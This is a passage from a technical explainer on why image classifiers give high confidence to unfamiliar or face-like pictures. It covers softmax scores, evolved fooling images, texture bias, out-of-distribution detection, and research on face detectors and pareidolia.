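By 2014, convolutional networks with many layers could sort ordinary photographs into a thousand categories with reasonable accuracy. They also assigned these categories to pictures that belonged to none of them, often with scores above 90%. This happened partly because of the formula that produces the scores and partly because of the image features that the networks had learned to use for classification.

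### How a poor match gets a high score

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw number called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1. With k classes and logits z₁ to zₖ, the score for class i is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₖ))

Dividing by the total makes the scores sum to 1. Suppose a classifier has only three classes and someone gives it a smiley, which fits none of them. With some invented logits, the calculation goes like this:

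| Class | Logit | e^(logit) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 2 | 7.39 | 93.6% |
| Cat | −1 | 0.37 | 4.7% |
| Boat | −2 | 0.14 | 1.7% |

The scores depend only on the differences between the logits. If the logits were −8, −11 and −12, the smiley would still get 93.6% for "clock", even though the evidence for every class would be much weaker. The score means that the picture is much more like a clock than like a cat or a boat, but it may still look very little like a clock.

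The scores only have to sum to 1, so three classes could get 33% each, but their logits would have to be almost equal. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out that the exponential turns small differences between logits into large differences between scores, so even splits are uncommon. If one logit is 3 higher than another, as in the table, its score is about 20 times as large. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its top score averaged 91%. The average was 92% for printed characters from another collection.

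### A thousand categories and no face

Researchers usually trained and tested these networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists the 1,000 classes of the standard 2012 version, which include "totem pole", "mask" and "jack-o'-lantern". There is no class for faces, smileys, electrical outlets or people in general. The only classes for kinds of people are baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver.

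A network limited to this list can't label the carving on a totem pole as a face. It can correctly label the image "totem pole", but it might do so because of the tall outline, the painted wood or the trees in the background, so even a score of 99% would not show that it had responded to the carved face. If the carving were in a museum case without its pole, "mask" might be the nearest available label. No label on the list is correct for a smiley. The network might output "jack-o'-lantern" because of the arrangement of the features, "lemon" because of the colour, or a label that no person would think of. These are guesses based on the list of classes, not test results.

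ImageNet has no face class, but *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) found at least one face in 17% of its pictures. People appear alongside the labelled objects, for example sitting on chairs or walking dogs. Faces appear in 59% of clothing pictures and 48% of musical instrument pictures, but in fewer than 2% of bird pictures. A network could therefore learn to treat a face as weak evidence for an accordion.

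Networks can classify pictures almost as well without this cue. Yang and colleagues blurred the faces and retrained a range of networks on the blurred pictures. Top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct class is among a network's five highest-scoring answers, fell by an average of only 0.4 percentage points. But networks may still use faces when they are visible.

To find human faces, the team first ran Amazon's face detector, Rekognition, and then paid people to correct its boxes. In 50 pictures of gorillas, the detector reported 32 false faces, and seven remained after the corrections. A detector meant for human faces could make the same mistake with a bear carved on a totem pole.

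### Pictures evolved to get high scores

Random noise is a crude test because nobody chose it to mislead the network. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) instead searched for pictures with the highest scores they could get, the kind of search Grace's critics worried about. They used AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs.

Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm. The program took a picture, changed it at random and ran it through AlexNet. If the new version beat the highest score so far for any of the 1,000 classes, the program kept it as the top-scoring picture for that class. Then it picked another picture and repeated the process.

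In one version of the experiment, the program changed pixels independently, which produced pictures like television static. After 20,000 generations, the median score across the classes was 21.59%, though for 45 classes the static scored at least 99%. In the other version, the program evolved a formula that calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tended to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. After 5,000 generations, the median score for these patterns was 88.11%, about the same as for real photographs, and many reached 99.99%.

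Nguyen and colleagues judged that people would not recognise the objects in these pictures, but a viewer who was told the class could often see which features had produced the score. The "starfish" picture had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. To score highly, a picture only needed features that set its class apart from the other 999, and the search did not reward including the rest of the object. Many of the pictures repeated the same feature. Removing some of the copies often lowered the score slightly, so the repetition had added to the network's confidence.

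The researchers argue that a classifier divides the space of all possible pictures among its classes, and the vast majority of those pictures look like nothing in its training set. The region assigned to "starfish" can be far larger than the part that starfish photographs occupy. A picture in that region that is far from the border with any other class can score near 100% without resembling a starfish.

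Some of the misleading features fooled more than one network. When the researchers evolved pictures for one ImageNet network and gave them to another with the same design but different random starting values, both networks gave the same top class for about 64% of the pictures. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the figure was about 20%. Even when the researchers averaged the scores of three differently designed networks, they could still evolve pictures that scored at least 90% for 231 classes. Viola and Jones had also run into correlated errors when they combined face detectors.

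Nguyen and colleagues also tried training on the mistakes, as Rowley, Baluja and Kanade had done with false faces. They added a 1,001st class to ImageNet, filled it with 9,000 of the evolved pictures and trained a new network. The median confidence score for newly evolved pictures fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The method failed for a network trained on handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds of retraining. The researchers suspected that the patterned pictures were easier to tell from photographs than from digits. If so, the ImageNet network may have learned to recognise one style of artificial picture and could still be fooled by others.

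All of these pictures came from a deliberate search over thousands of generations. They show that a classifier can give a high score to a picture with almost nothing of the object in it, but we can't use them to estimate how often an outlet or a carving would get a high score by accident.

### DeepDream

A search can also start from an ordinary photograph. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, June 2015) presented the technique that became known as DeepDream, and Google released the program the following month. The user gives a trained network a picture and chooses part of the network, such as the output for one class or a whole middle layer. The program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect that part's response. It then changes all the pixels slightly to strengthen the response, and repeats the process on the new picture.

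If x is the picture, a(x) the strength of the response and η a small step size, each round replaces x with

x + η · ∂a/∂x

DeepDream uses a calculation similar to the one used in training, but it changes the picture instead of the network's internal numbers. If a curve in a cloud weakly activates a part of the network that responds to eyes, the first round of changes makes the curve look slightly more like an eye. That strengthens the response, and the next round makes the resemblance stronger. After enough rounds, a person can see an eye there too.

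DeepDream, which people often compare to seeing animals in clouds, can produce an eye in a picture of a cloud even if the network would not have identified one in the original. The network's first response may have been far too weak to affect its answer. The result also depends on the training classes. ImageNet has 118 classes for dog breeds, so training on it encourages a network to learn many features of dogs, which DeepDream can then strengthen. A face in a DeepDream picture is therefore evidence of what the network has learned to detect, but only weak evidence of what it would mistake for a face.

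### Texture and shape

People can recognise a cat from its outline alone. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks also rely on shape. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture suggested different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures.

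| Viewer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, which were a substantial share for both people and networks. Even so, the difference is large. The networks also did much worse than people on the team's simpler tests with silhouettes and outline drawings, but those results are less convincing. As Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, a network might fail on a drawing just because drawings look so unlike its training photographs, whereas the mixed pictures had more natural surfaces.

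The bias toward texture came largely from the training pictures. The team repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the class, and trained another ResNet-50 on the result. This network chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the one trained on the original photographs. As with the earlier toy rules, a texture rule and a shape rule both fit the original photographs well, and the first network mostly learned the texture rule.

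The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the percentages don't describe current models. Researchers were still studying the problem in 2026, when *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* appeared.

Relying on texture could help a network tell carved faces from real ones, because cedar and skin have different surfaces even when the carving is shaped like a human face.

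### Adding up small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 that scores small square patches of a picture separately for every class. It averages each class's scores over the whole picture to get the logits, then applies softmax. BagNet can't use the picture's overall arrangement because the average doesn't depend on where the patches are.

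Using patches 33 pixels wide from pictures 224 pixels wide, BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached about 93% in Geirhos and colleagues' tests. With 17-pixel patches, BagNet still reached 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet. A program can therefore do well on ImageNet without any information about how the parts of an object fit together.

Brendel and Bethge did not test faces, but suppose such a classifier had a face class and divided a picture into 100 patches. Each of the two eye patches counts 8 towards "face", the mouth patch counts 6 and the others count 0. The average is 22/100, or 0.22. Moving the eyes and mouth to random places does not change the average, and replacing the mouth with a third eye raises it to 0.24, so three scattered eyes would score higher than a face. Brendel and Bethge make the same point about bicycles, where five unconnected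 wheels would score higher than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

The match would be less exact with real photographs, because cutting a face into pieces also creates new edges. People respond very differently. Their ratings fell steeply when Sharma and colleagues shuffled the pictures.

Ordinary networks can use larger structures, so the researchers tested whether they do. They scrambled pictures in a way that roughly preserved the local features that VGG-16 responds to. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. They also covered several patches of a picture, first one at a time and then all together. If a network treats the patches as independent evidence, the effects of covering each one should add up to the effect of covering them all. For VGG-16 they nearly did when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper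 and more accurate networks combined distant parts more, so the example of the three-eyed face applies better to VGG-16 than to them. Experimenters have since run a more direct test by giving shuffled faces to CLIP.

### Sheep in empty fields

BagNet also showed which patches contributed most to a class's score. For the tench, a large fish, these were often human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers pose for photos holding their catch. For "bridegroom", they showed the place where a suit meets a neck. Both cues are spurious, since fingers and suits also appear in photos without a tench or a bridegroom.

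The background can be a cue too. In Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), the optics researcher Janelle Shane described giving landscape photographs to Microsoft Azure's image-captioning service. It reported sheep every time she tried a green, treeless field that had none. Such programs also missed sheep in unexpected contexts, labelling sheep indoors as cats, sheep in someone's arms as dogs and sheep painted orange as flowers.

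Shane's explanation was that the training pictures labelled "sheep" had mostly shown such fields, so the program had learned to associate the word with the grass. She gave examples rather than error rates and did not examine the training pictures, but her explanation fits both kinds of mistake. By the same reasoning, a program that had learned "person" partly from collars, chairs and rooms might report a person in a photograph of a mask above a shirt, and the mask's features might contribute little to that answer.

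### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

A developer could avoid some of these errors by having the program decline to answer when a picture is unlike its training examples. The simplest method is to treat a picture as out-of-distribution if its top softmax score is below a threshold.

A threshold on the top score can still help separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, because familiar pictures usually score even higher than the 91% average for noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how often a randomly chosen familiar picture got a higher top score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 90% for digits against the same noise and 85% for digits against printed characters. The score is therefore useful for comparing pictures, even though it is an unreliable measure of confidence. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set,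 and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the method as a general-purpose baseline that was hard to beat.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which makes small calculated changes to each picture so that familiar and unfamiliar ones are easier to tell apart. With 95% of familiar pictures accepted, ODIN cut the share of unfamiliar pictures also accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, noted that ODIN's settings were specific to each source of unfamiliar pictures. Developers can't choose settings this way for pictures they haven't anticipated.

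Their own method, outlier exposure, also trains the network on a large, varied collection of pictures that belong to none of its classes. For ordinary training pictures, the method still penalizes the network for giving the correct class a low score. For the outliers, the penalty grows as the network's scores move away from an even split among the classes. The researchers then tested the method on other kinds of unfamiliar pictures. In the table, a false alarm is a familiar picture wrongly flagged as unfamiliar when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

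| Training pictures | False alarms, top score alone | False alarms after outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 kinds of object | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| 365 kinds of scene | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The top score alone worked poorly at detecting unfamiliar images for the networks with hundreds of classes. Outlier exposure helped a lot, but the scene network still rejected more than a quarter of the images it should have accepted. These results are for networks from 2018, many of which used images only 32 or 64 pixels wide.

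Training on outliers helped even when they did not resemble the test pictures. With natural photographs as outliers, the house-number network got better at flagging emoji-like icons, and false alarms fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their resemblance to the test pictures. When the researchers used photographs with added noise as outliers, the network learned to recognise the noise and got no better at detecting anything else.

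A classifier can flag a smiley as unfamiliar without determining whether it is a face. A developer using outlier exposure has to decide whether to include drawn and carved faces among the outliers. Including them would make sense for a program that counts visitors to a museum, but a program that catalogues the museum's masks would learn to give low-confidence answers for the faces it is supposed to find.

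## How modern face detectors respond to faces in everyday objects

Unlike the ImageNet classifiers, which always name something, a face detector has two classes, "face" and "not a face". Developers train it on large amounts of background as well as on faces. Hamilton and colleagues tested a leading detector on their five thousand pictures of face-like objects, and it missed most of the faces. They then changed its training to see what would make it find more.

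### How RetinaFace finds a face

*RetinaFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019) introduced the detector, a convolutional network that examines a whole picture in one pass. The program covers the picture with a fixed set of overlapping squares, called anchors, and the network scores each one as "face" or "not a face". A picture of 640 by 640 pixels has 102,300 anchors, from 16 to 406 pixels wide. Three quarters of them belong to the finest grid, which is meant to detect tiny faces. Deng and colleagues accepted that this grid would increase the risk of false positives.

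The two scores come from a softmax, so a face score of 10% means that the network gave "not a face" 90%.

During training, the program compares each anchor with the boxes people have drawn around real faces. It divides the area that the anchor and a box share by the total area they cover, a measure called intersection over union. An anchor counts as a face if this is above 0.5 and as background if it is below 0.3, and the program ignores those in between. More than 99% of the remaining anchors are background, so the program trains on only the background anchors that the network currently gets most wrong, using at least three for every face. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade collected their network's mistakes between rounds of training, whereas RetinaFace's program finds new ones throughout training.

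The network also learns to mark the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth on every real face. Deng and colleagues found that this made it slightly better at finding faces in difficult photographs.

RetinaFace's training photographs come from WIDER FACE, a collection of 32,203 pictures with 393,703 labelled faces. If the front of a parked car in one of these pictures gets a high face score, the training program will select it as a hard negative and train the network to reject it. RetinaFace may therefore have been trained to reject some illusory faces, depending on what was in the backgrounds.

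### The Faces in Things collection

To test the detector on objects that look like faces, Hamilton and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion captioned images from the web. They used CLIP to find matches for phrases such as "accidental faces" and "[object] looks like a face". This produced about 20,000 candidates, according to *AI pareidolia*, an article from MIT CSAIL, where Hamilton was a doctoral student. The researchers removed duplicates and any pictures that contained a real human or animal face.

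A single annotator went through the candidate images until finding five thousand that contained a face. Hamilton told MIT CSAIL that his mother, a retired banker, had spent "countless hours" on the labelling. For each picture, the annotator drew a box around the face and answered questions about how hard it was to spot, whether it was accidental or deliberate, what it most resembled and what emotion it showed. The researchers then checked the labels for errors.

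| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Hard to spot? | Easy 69%, medium 17%, hard 14% |
| Accident or design? | Accident 47%, design 53% |
| What does it resemble? | Human 25%, animal 21%, cartoon 21%, robot 11%, alien 6%, other 16% |
| Emotion | Neutral 49%, happy 31%, all others 20% |

The researchers call the collection Faces in Things. They describe 31% of the faces, those labelled medium or hard, as challenging to spot.

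The annotator classed more than half of the collection as depicted faces, which a detector is arguably right to report. The published scores cover the whole collection, so we can't tell whether detectors treat the accidental faces differently.

The search probably favoured striking examples, because a picture that matches "looks like a face" is likely to be one somebody had already noticed and shared. The labels are also one person's judgments, as Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge. Another annotator might have missed some faces or seen others.

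### What average precision measures

Hamilton and colleagues scored the detector by average precision, which combines precision (the share of the detector's boxes that are right) and recall (the share of the faces that it finds).

Suppose a set of pictures contains four faces and a detector returns three boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the first and third boxes are right and the second is wrong. Precision, the share of boxes so far that are right, is 100% when the detector finds its first face and 67% when it finds its second, because two of its three boxes are then right. The two faces it never finds count as zero. In a simple version of the calculation, the average over the four faces is 42%.

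A detector with an average precision of 10% may therefore have found more than 10% of the faces, along with many false boxes. Average precision also includes boxes with very low confidence, which a user with a normal threshold would never see.

A low score on Faces in Things is desirable for a program meant to find people, because the score measures how closely the program's boxes match those the annotator drew around faces in objects.

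### Scores before and after extra training

The researchers tested two versions of RetinaFace, one built on MobileNet, a compact network, and the other on the larger ResNet50. They then trained each version for ten more rounds. Nine tenths of the training pictures were of a new kind, and the rest came from WIDER FACE, to preserve what the network had already learned. As a control, they also ran the procedure with human faces only, in case extra training of any sort changed the results.

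The animal pictures came from AnimalWeb, a collection of 22,451 faces from 334 species. For illusory faces, the researchers trained on 70% of Faces in Things and tested on the other 30%.

| Extra training | MobileNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces (control) | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

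Without extra training, both versions of RetinaFace scored very low on Faces in Things. For comparison, Deng and colleagues reported an average precision of 91.4% for a larger version on the hardest WIDER FACE test photographs. On Faces in Things, the ResNet50 version scored lower than the MobileNet version. A stronger network may be better at rejecting things that only resemble faces, but two networks are too few to establish this.

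Chen and colleagues also ran a different version of RetinaFace on 4,522 of the labelled faces. They cropped each picture closely around the face and counted any detection as a response. RetinaFace responded to 51 of the faces, or 1.1%. The response rate was 2.5% for faces that the annotator had described as human-like and 0.7% for the others. It was lowest, at 0.1%, for faces that looked like cartoon characters, the group closest to a smiley. RetinaFace also responded more often to faces that are easy for people to notice (41 of 2,726) than to hard ones (2 of 813).

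A general object detector, YOLOv8, reported a person in 8.6% of the same crops, but the illusory faces do not seem to have caused this much higher rate. On a subset of 400 pictures, it reported a person in 6.25% of the face-like regions and in 6.5% of crops taken from elsewhere in the same photographs.

Even the detectors trained on illusory faces reached only about a third of a perfect score. They had roughly 3,500 training pictures, and some of the faces are hard to see. Hamilton and colleagues did not have a second annotator draw boxes on the same pictures, so we don't know how well a person would do. The gap they describe between people and machines measures only how far the detectors' results are from one person's labels.

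### How much animal faces helped

Hamilton and colleagues wrote that animal faces roughly doubled the detectors' ability to find illusory faces and closed about half of the gap between a detector trained on people and one trained on illusory faces. The share of the gap that closed is

(animal score − control score) / (illusory-face score − control score)

This is (15.4 − 3.6)/(27.1 − 3.6), or 50%, for ResNet50 and (16.7 − 9.8)/(33.9 − 9.8), or 29%, for MobileNet. "About half" is therefore accurate for ResNet50 but too high for MobileNet.

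Scores clearly improved in both networks, but by very different amounts, so "roughly doubled" is a loose average. The MobileNet score rose by 70%, while the ResNet50 score more than quadrupled from a very low start. The conference slides from Hamilton and colleagues give the improvement as 92%, which matches neither column of the published table.

The researchers also tried altering the human photographs instead of adding new kinds of face. They blurred them, added noise or fog, or applied a Sobel filter, which keeps edges and removes most surface texture. The Sobel filter, motion blur, random noise and fog each helped slightly, but most other changes did not help. On the slides, the Sobel filter improves the score by 21%, far less than adding animal faces does.

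Given the work on texture and shape, the lack of skin texture could explain why detectors ignore a face-like outlet. Training without texture helped less than might be expected if this were the main reason, but that doesn't settle the question, because a network trained on outlines of human faces has still learned only about human faces.

Training on illusory faces also helped the detectors find animals, more than any of the other changes did. In the internal representations of a network trained on both kinds, animal and illusory faces tended to be close together, with human faces further away. In a further test, the network was more likely to confuse animal and illusory faces with each other than to confuse either with human faces.

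Some of this similarity could come from how the pictures were taken. WIDER FACE has about 12 labelled faces per picture, many of them small, whereas most pictures in Faces in Things show one object. If the animal pictures also tend to show a single large face, extra training on them might teach a detector about framing as well as faces. Training on human portraits with the same framing would have separated the two explanations.

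### Does the animal result explain why people see faces?

Hamilton and colleagues suggested that face pareidolia may come partly from an evolutionary need to detect many kinds of face. An ancestor who could spot a predator's face in the undergrowth, or see which way a prey animal was looking, would have had an advantage. A face detector broad enough to recognise tigers and deer might also respond to tree bark. Hamilton told MIT CSAIL that the result pointed to something deeper than human social behaviour, "like quickly spotting a lurking tiger".

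The experiment supports a claim about cause in the detectors, because the researchers changed only the training pictures and the detectors then found more illusory faces. Nobody could do this with people because, as Hamilton said in *Faces everywhere*, an article in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, every human being has seen an animal.

The detectors may already have been trained on pictures of animals. Deng and colleagues built their version of RetinaFace on a network trained to classify ImageNet pictures, a large share of which show animals. If Hamilton's versions started in a similar way, they had learned what animals look like but not that an animal's face counts as a face. The experiment would then show the effect of widening the definition of "face", rather than the effect of showing the detectors animals for the first time.

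The inference from detectors to evolution is much weaker. Greg Borenstein, a former member of an MIT Media Lab research group who was not involved in the work, objected in The Tech that algorithms detect faces in objects because of how developers train them, and that each algorithm will do so differently. A few rounds of extra training on labelled pictures are also more like what an animal learns in its lifetime than what its species inherits.

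Training on face-like objects also made the detectors better at finding animals, so the effect works in both directions. This transfer shows that the two kinds of picture have something in common, but not which of them mattered in human evolution. It is not evidence, for example, that people evolved to see faces in outlets so that they could find deer.

Hamilton and colleagues also pointed to the speed of the brain's response and to pareidolia in rhesus monkeys. Both are consistent with an inherited face detector. But monkeys could have a broad face detector for recognising other monkeys, so this evidence does not favour spotting predators over social life as the explanation.

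In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) proposed a rival explanation that doesn't involve animals, which is that pareidolia results from optimising a visual system to recognise both faces and objects. Even on the most favourable figures, animal faces explain only half of the gap. Pietro Perona, a computer-vision researcher at Caltech, likewise told MIT CSAIL that learning from examples, including animals, "goes only half-way" to explaining the phenomenon.

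### A template for faces in noise

People rarely see faces in a blank wall or television static. Hamilton and colleagues built two mathematical models to explain why some textures produce more illusory faces than others.

The first model compares a random picture with a stored template of a face. It represents every picture as a sum of simple patterns, which the researchers call modes. These could be waves of light and dark, ranging from one wave across the whole picture to ripples a few pixels wide. Each mode has a coefficient, which is its strength in the picture.

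In a random picture, the coefficient of pattern i comes from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σᵢ. The face template requires a particular value, aᵢ. A detector doesn't insist on an exact match, so the model has a tolerance, γᵢ, for how far the coefficient can be from aᵢ before the picture stops looking like the template. Averaged over all random pictures, the likelihood of a match on this pattern is

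P(aᵢ) = 1/√(2π(γᵢ² + σᵢ²)) · e^(−aᵢ² / (2(σᵢ² + γᵢ²)))

This is a probability density, so it is useful for comparing one kind of random picture with another but does not give the chance of seeing a face.

When σᵢ is small, the exponential in the formula is tiny because the pattern is almost never strong enough to reach the target. When σᵢ is large, the fraction in front of the exponential is small because the pattern, though often strong enough, varies so widely in strength that it seldom lands near the target. If the target is larger than the tolerance, the best value of σᵢ² is aᵢ² − γᵢ².

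For a target of 3 and a tolerance of 1, the formula gives 0.004 when σᵢ = 0, meaning the pattern is missing from every picture. The result rises to 0.081, about 18 times as much, at the best value, σᵢ ≈ 2.8, and falls back to 0.013 at σᵢ = 30.

A face needs many patterns at once, and the model treats them as independent and multiplies their likelihoods. A picture made only of broad patterns is too blurry to form a face, while one with a great deal of fine detail could form a perfect face only if hundreds of patterns all took the right values by chance. Hamilton and colleagues found that the likelihood of a face peaks between these two levels of detail. The model also predicts that illusory faces will match real ones in their broad areas of light and dark but not in their fine detail, so a coffee stain can have eyes and a mouth but no eyelashes.

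The researchers note that assuming independence makes the model underestimate how often faces appear. Comparing a whole picture with one template is also a crude way to detect a face.

### Counting eyes, noses and mouths

The second model divides a face into M regions, each of which must contain one particular feature, such as an eye at the upper left or a mouth at the bottom. A random picture has features scattered over it. The model detects a face only if each region contains exactly one copy of the right feature and none of the features that belong in other regions.

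If each kind of feature turns up on average λ times in a region, and the features fall independently of one another, the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly n copies is λⁿe^(−λ)/n!. This gives the probability of a face in three steps:

1. The chance of exactly one copy of the right feature in a region is λe^(−λ).
2. The chance that all M − 1 wrong features are absent from the region is e^(−λ(M − 1)). Multiplying by the result of the first step gives λe^(−λM).
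3. All M regions have to meet these conditions, so the probability of a face is (λe^(−λM))^M, or λ^M e^(−λM²).

Hamilton and colleagues printed a general formula with e^(−λ(M − 1)) for each region, where this derivation has e^(−λM). Their general formula appears to lack the factor e^(−λ) from the first step. Their formula for M = 4, λ⁴e^(−16λ), includes that factor and agrees with the derivation.

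The peak is where the logarithm, M ln λ − λM², has zero slope. The slope is M/λ − M², which is zero when λ = 1/M. At that rate, each region contains one feature of any kind on average, which is also the number a face requires.

For a face with two eyes, a nose and a mouth, M is 4 and the peak is at λ = 0.25:

| Rate λ | Average features per region | Probability of a face | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
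| 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 356,000 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 14,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8,900,000 |

Most regions are empty at the lowest rate. At the highest rate, there are many eyes and mouths, but almost every region also contains something that doesn't belong there.

The peak's exact position depends on the model's assumptions. The formula treats the left and right eyes as different features. If they count as the same feature, only two wrong kinds of feature have to be excluded from each region, and the peak moves to λ = 1/3.

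These probabilities are for a face at one place and size. The chance of finding a face somewhere in a picture is different, because a picture has many places where one could appear. Finer noise leaves room for more small faces, so the chance for a whole picture could peak at finer detail.

The model's criteria for a face are also much stricter than people's. Many people see a face in an outlet even though it has no nose. The model would reject a face with a third eye, which a person would find odd but still recognize as a face.

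### Counting faces in noise

Both models predict that people will see the most faces in pictures of medium complexity. To test this, Hamilton and colleagues generated random noise and filtered out the finer detail. They used nine filter widths, each twice the one before, ranging from narrow filters that left only soft blobs to wide ones that let through a fine grain.

Fourteen people each saw 90 different noise pictures three times in random order and typed the number of faces they saw, from zero to nine. The researchers told them that there were no correct answers and to count any human or animal face they felt they saw.

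On average, people reported the most faces at a filter width of 16. Some participants saw far fewer faces than others, but everyone's reports peaked at or near that width. The researchers showed two groups of participants different pictures and found no significant difference between the groups, so the peak did not come from a few blobs that happened to look like faces.

Response times fell only slightly for the finest noise, which suggests that people kept looking rather than tiring of the search and just typing zero. To check whether the results arose because human eyes are poor at seeing very fine detail, the researchers tested two more people with the pictures at half the size, which changes how fine the detail appears. They got a similar curve, but two people are too few to settle the matter.

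The experiment is small, and the instructions probably encouraged people to find faces. Lin, Qin and colleagues note in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) that people led to expect faces or letters report them in about a third of pure-noise pictures. Tomonaga's work on chimpanzees, *I've just seen a face* (2025), distinguishes an automatic response to face-like arrangements from an active search for faces. Hamilton's participants were certainly searching. The instructions were the same at every width, so they can't easily explain the peak, but people who weren't looking for faces might have reported far fewer.

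The researchers then showed 5,000 noise pictures to the detectors that had received extra training, and counted every box with a confidence above 10%. These detectors also reported the most faces in pictures of medium complexity.

At that cut-off, the count includes boxes that a detector scored up to nine times as high for "not a face" as for "face". Many of these detections could disappear at the 50% threshold used in ordinary practice. The result therefore shows where the detectors' weak responses are most common, but it doesn't measure how often a detector in ordinary use would report a face in noise.

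Almost any program that looks for a face-like arrangement should have a peak like the one people and modern detectors share. A nearly blank picture contains little for it to respond to, and very fine noise seldom forms parts as large as an eye or a mouth, so it should respond most somewhere in between. The researchers also found a peak in the Viola-Jones detector, which only compares the brightness of rectangles. Since such different systems all have one, a peak can't show that people and modern detectors recognise faces in the same way.

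The peak also can't be used to decide which of the two models is better, because both predict it. Hamilton and colleagues fitted the template model's curve to the human counts, but they chose its settings after seeing the data. A better test would use the models to predict how the peak moves when the task changes, for example when people look for a simpler pattern than a face. In the feature model, the peak for a target with two parts is at λ = 0.5, so people should find it most often in noise with more features than is best for finding faces.

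## How training shapes a network's response to illusory faces and to noise

Hamilton and colleagues gave a detector extra training on animals, which made it find more illusory faces. Networks respond to faces to some degree even without training, but this experiment could not show how much of the response comes from training, because the detector had already learned to detect human faces.

### Face-selective units before training

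Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random connection strengths instead of training it. They examined the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer. Each unit is a number that the network calculates for one feature at one position in the picture. The researchers gave the network 200 greyscale pictures from each of six classes: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They called a unit face-selective if its average response to faces was significantly higher than to any other class.

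About 250 units per network, or 0.6% of the layer, met this standard. At the significance level the team used, chance would account for fewer than 43. The units also responded more strongly to faces in other collections. They responded no more strongly to scrambled faces than to ordinary objects, so they were not just reacting to eyes or skin.

A unit in a deep layer combines many simpler light and dark patterns. When the connections are random, so are the combinations, and among tens of thousands of units a few happen to match the broad layout that most faces share. This explanation is not specific to faces. Among the units whose preferred pictures the team reconstructed, 465 were selective for faces and 772 for horns. The researchers also tested the thousand ImageNet classes and found selective units for 39, mostly objects with a simple, consistent layout, such as the gazania, a daisy-like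 flower.

However, the random network cannot label a picture as a face on its own, so Baek and colleagues had to train a separate classifier on its units' responses to labelled pictures.

The researchers also trained AlexNet on three versions of ImageNet. Its face-selective units became less selective after training on a version without recognisable faces or on the ordinary version, which contains unlabelled faces. They became more selective only after training on a version with an added class of labelled faces. That network had fewer face-selective units than the untrained one, but it supported more accurate face detection. Training apparently sharpened the accidental selectivity of some units and eliminated it in others.

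These tests used real faces and ordinary objects, so they do not show what kind of training would make a network treat a face-like bell pepper as similar to a face.

### Five networks with different tasks

Gupta and Dobs proposed that pareidolia comes from learning to recognise both faces and objects. To test this, they trained five networks of the same design, VGG16. The face pictures showed 1,714 people, and the object pictures came from 423 ImageNet categories. None of the networks trained on illusory faces.

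The networks differed in the answers they had to learn. A network trained on face identification had to identify the person in each picture. In face detection, every face picture had the same label, "face". Object categorisation and object detection differed in the same way, so a network trained on object detection had to give a teapot and a bus the same label.

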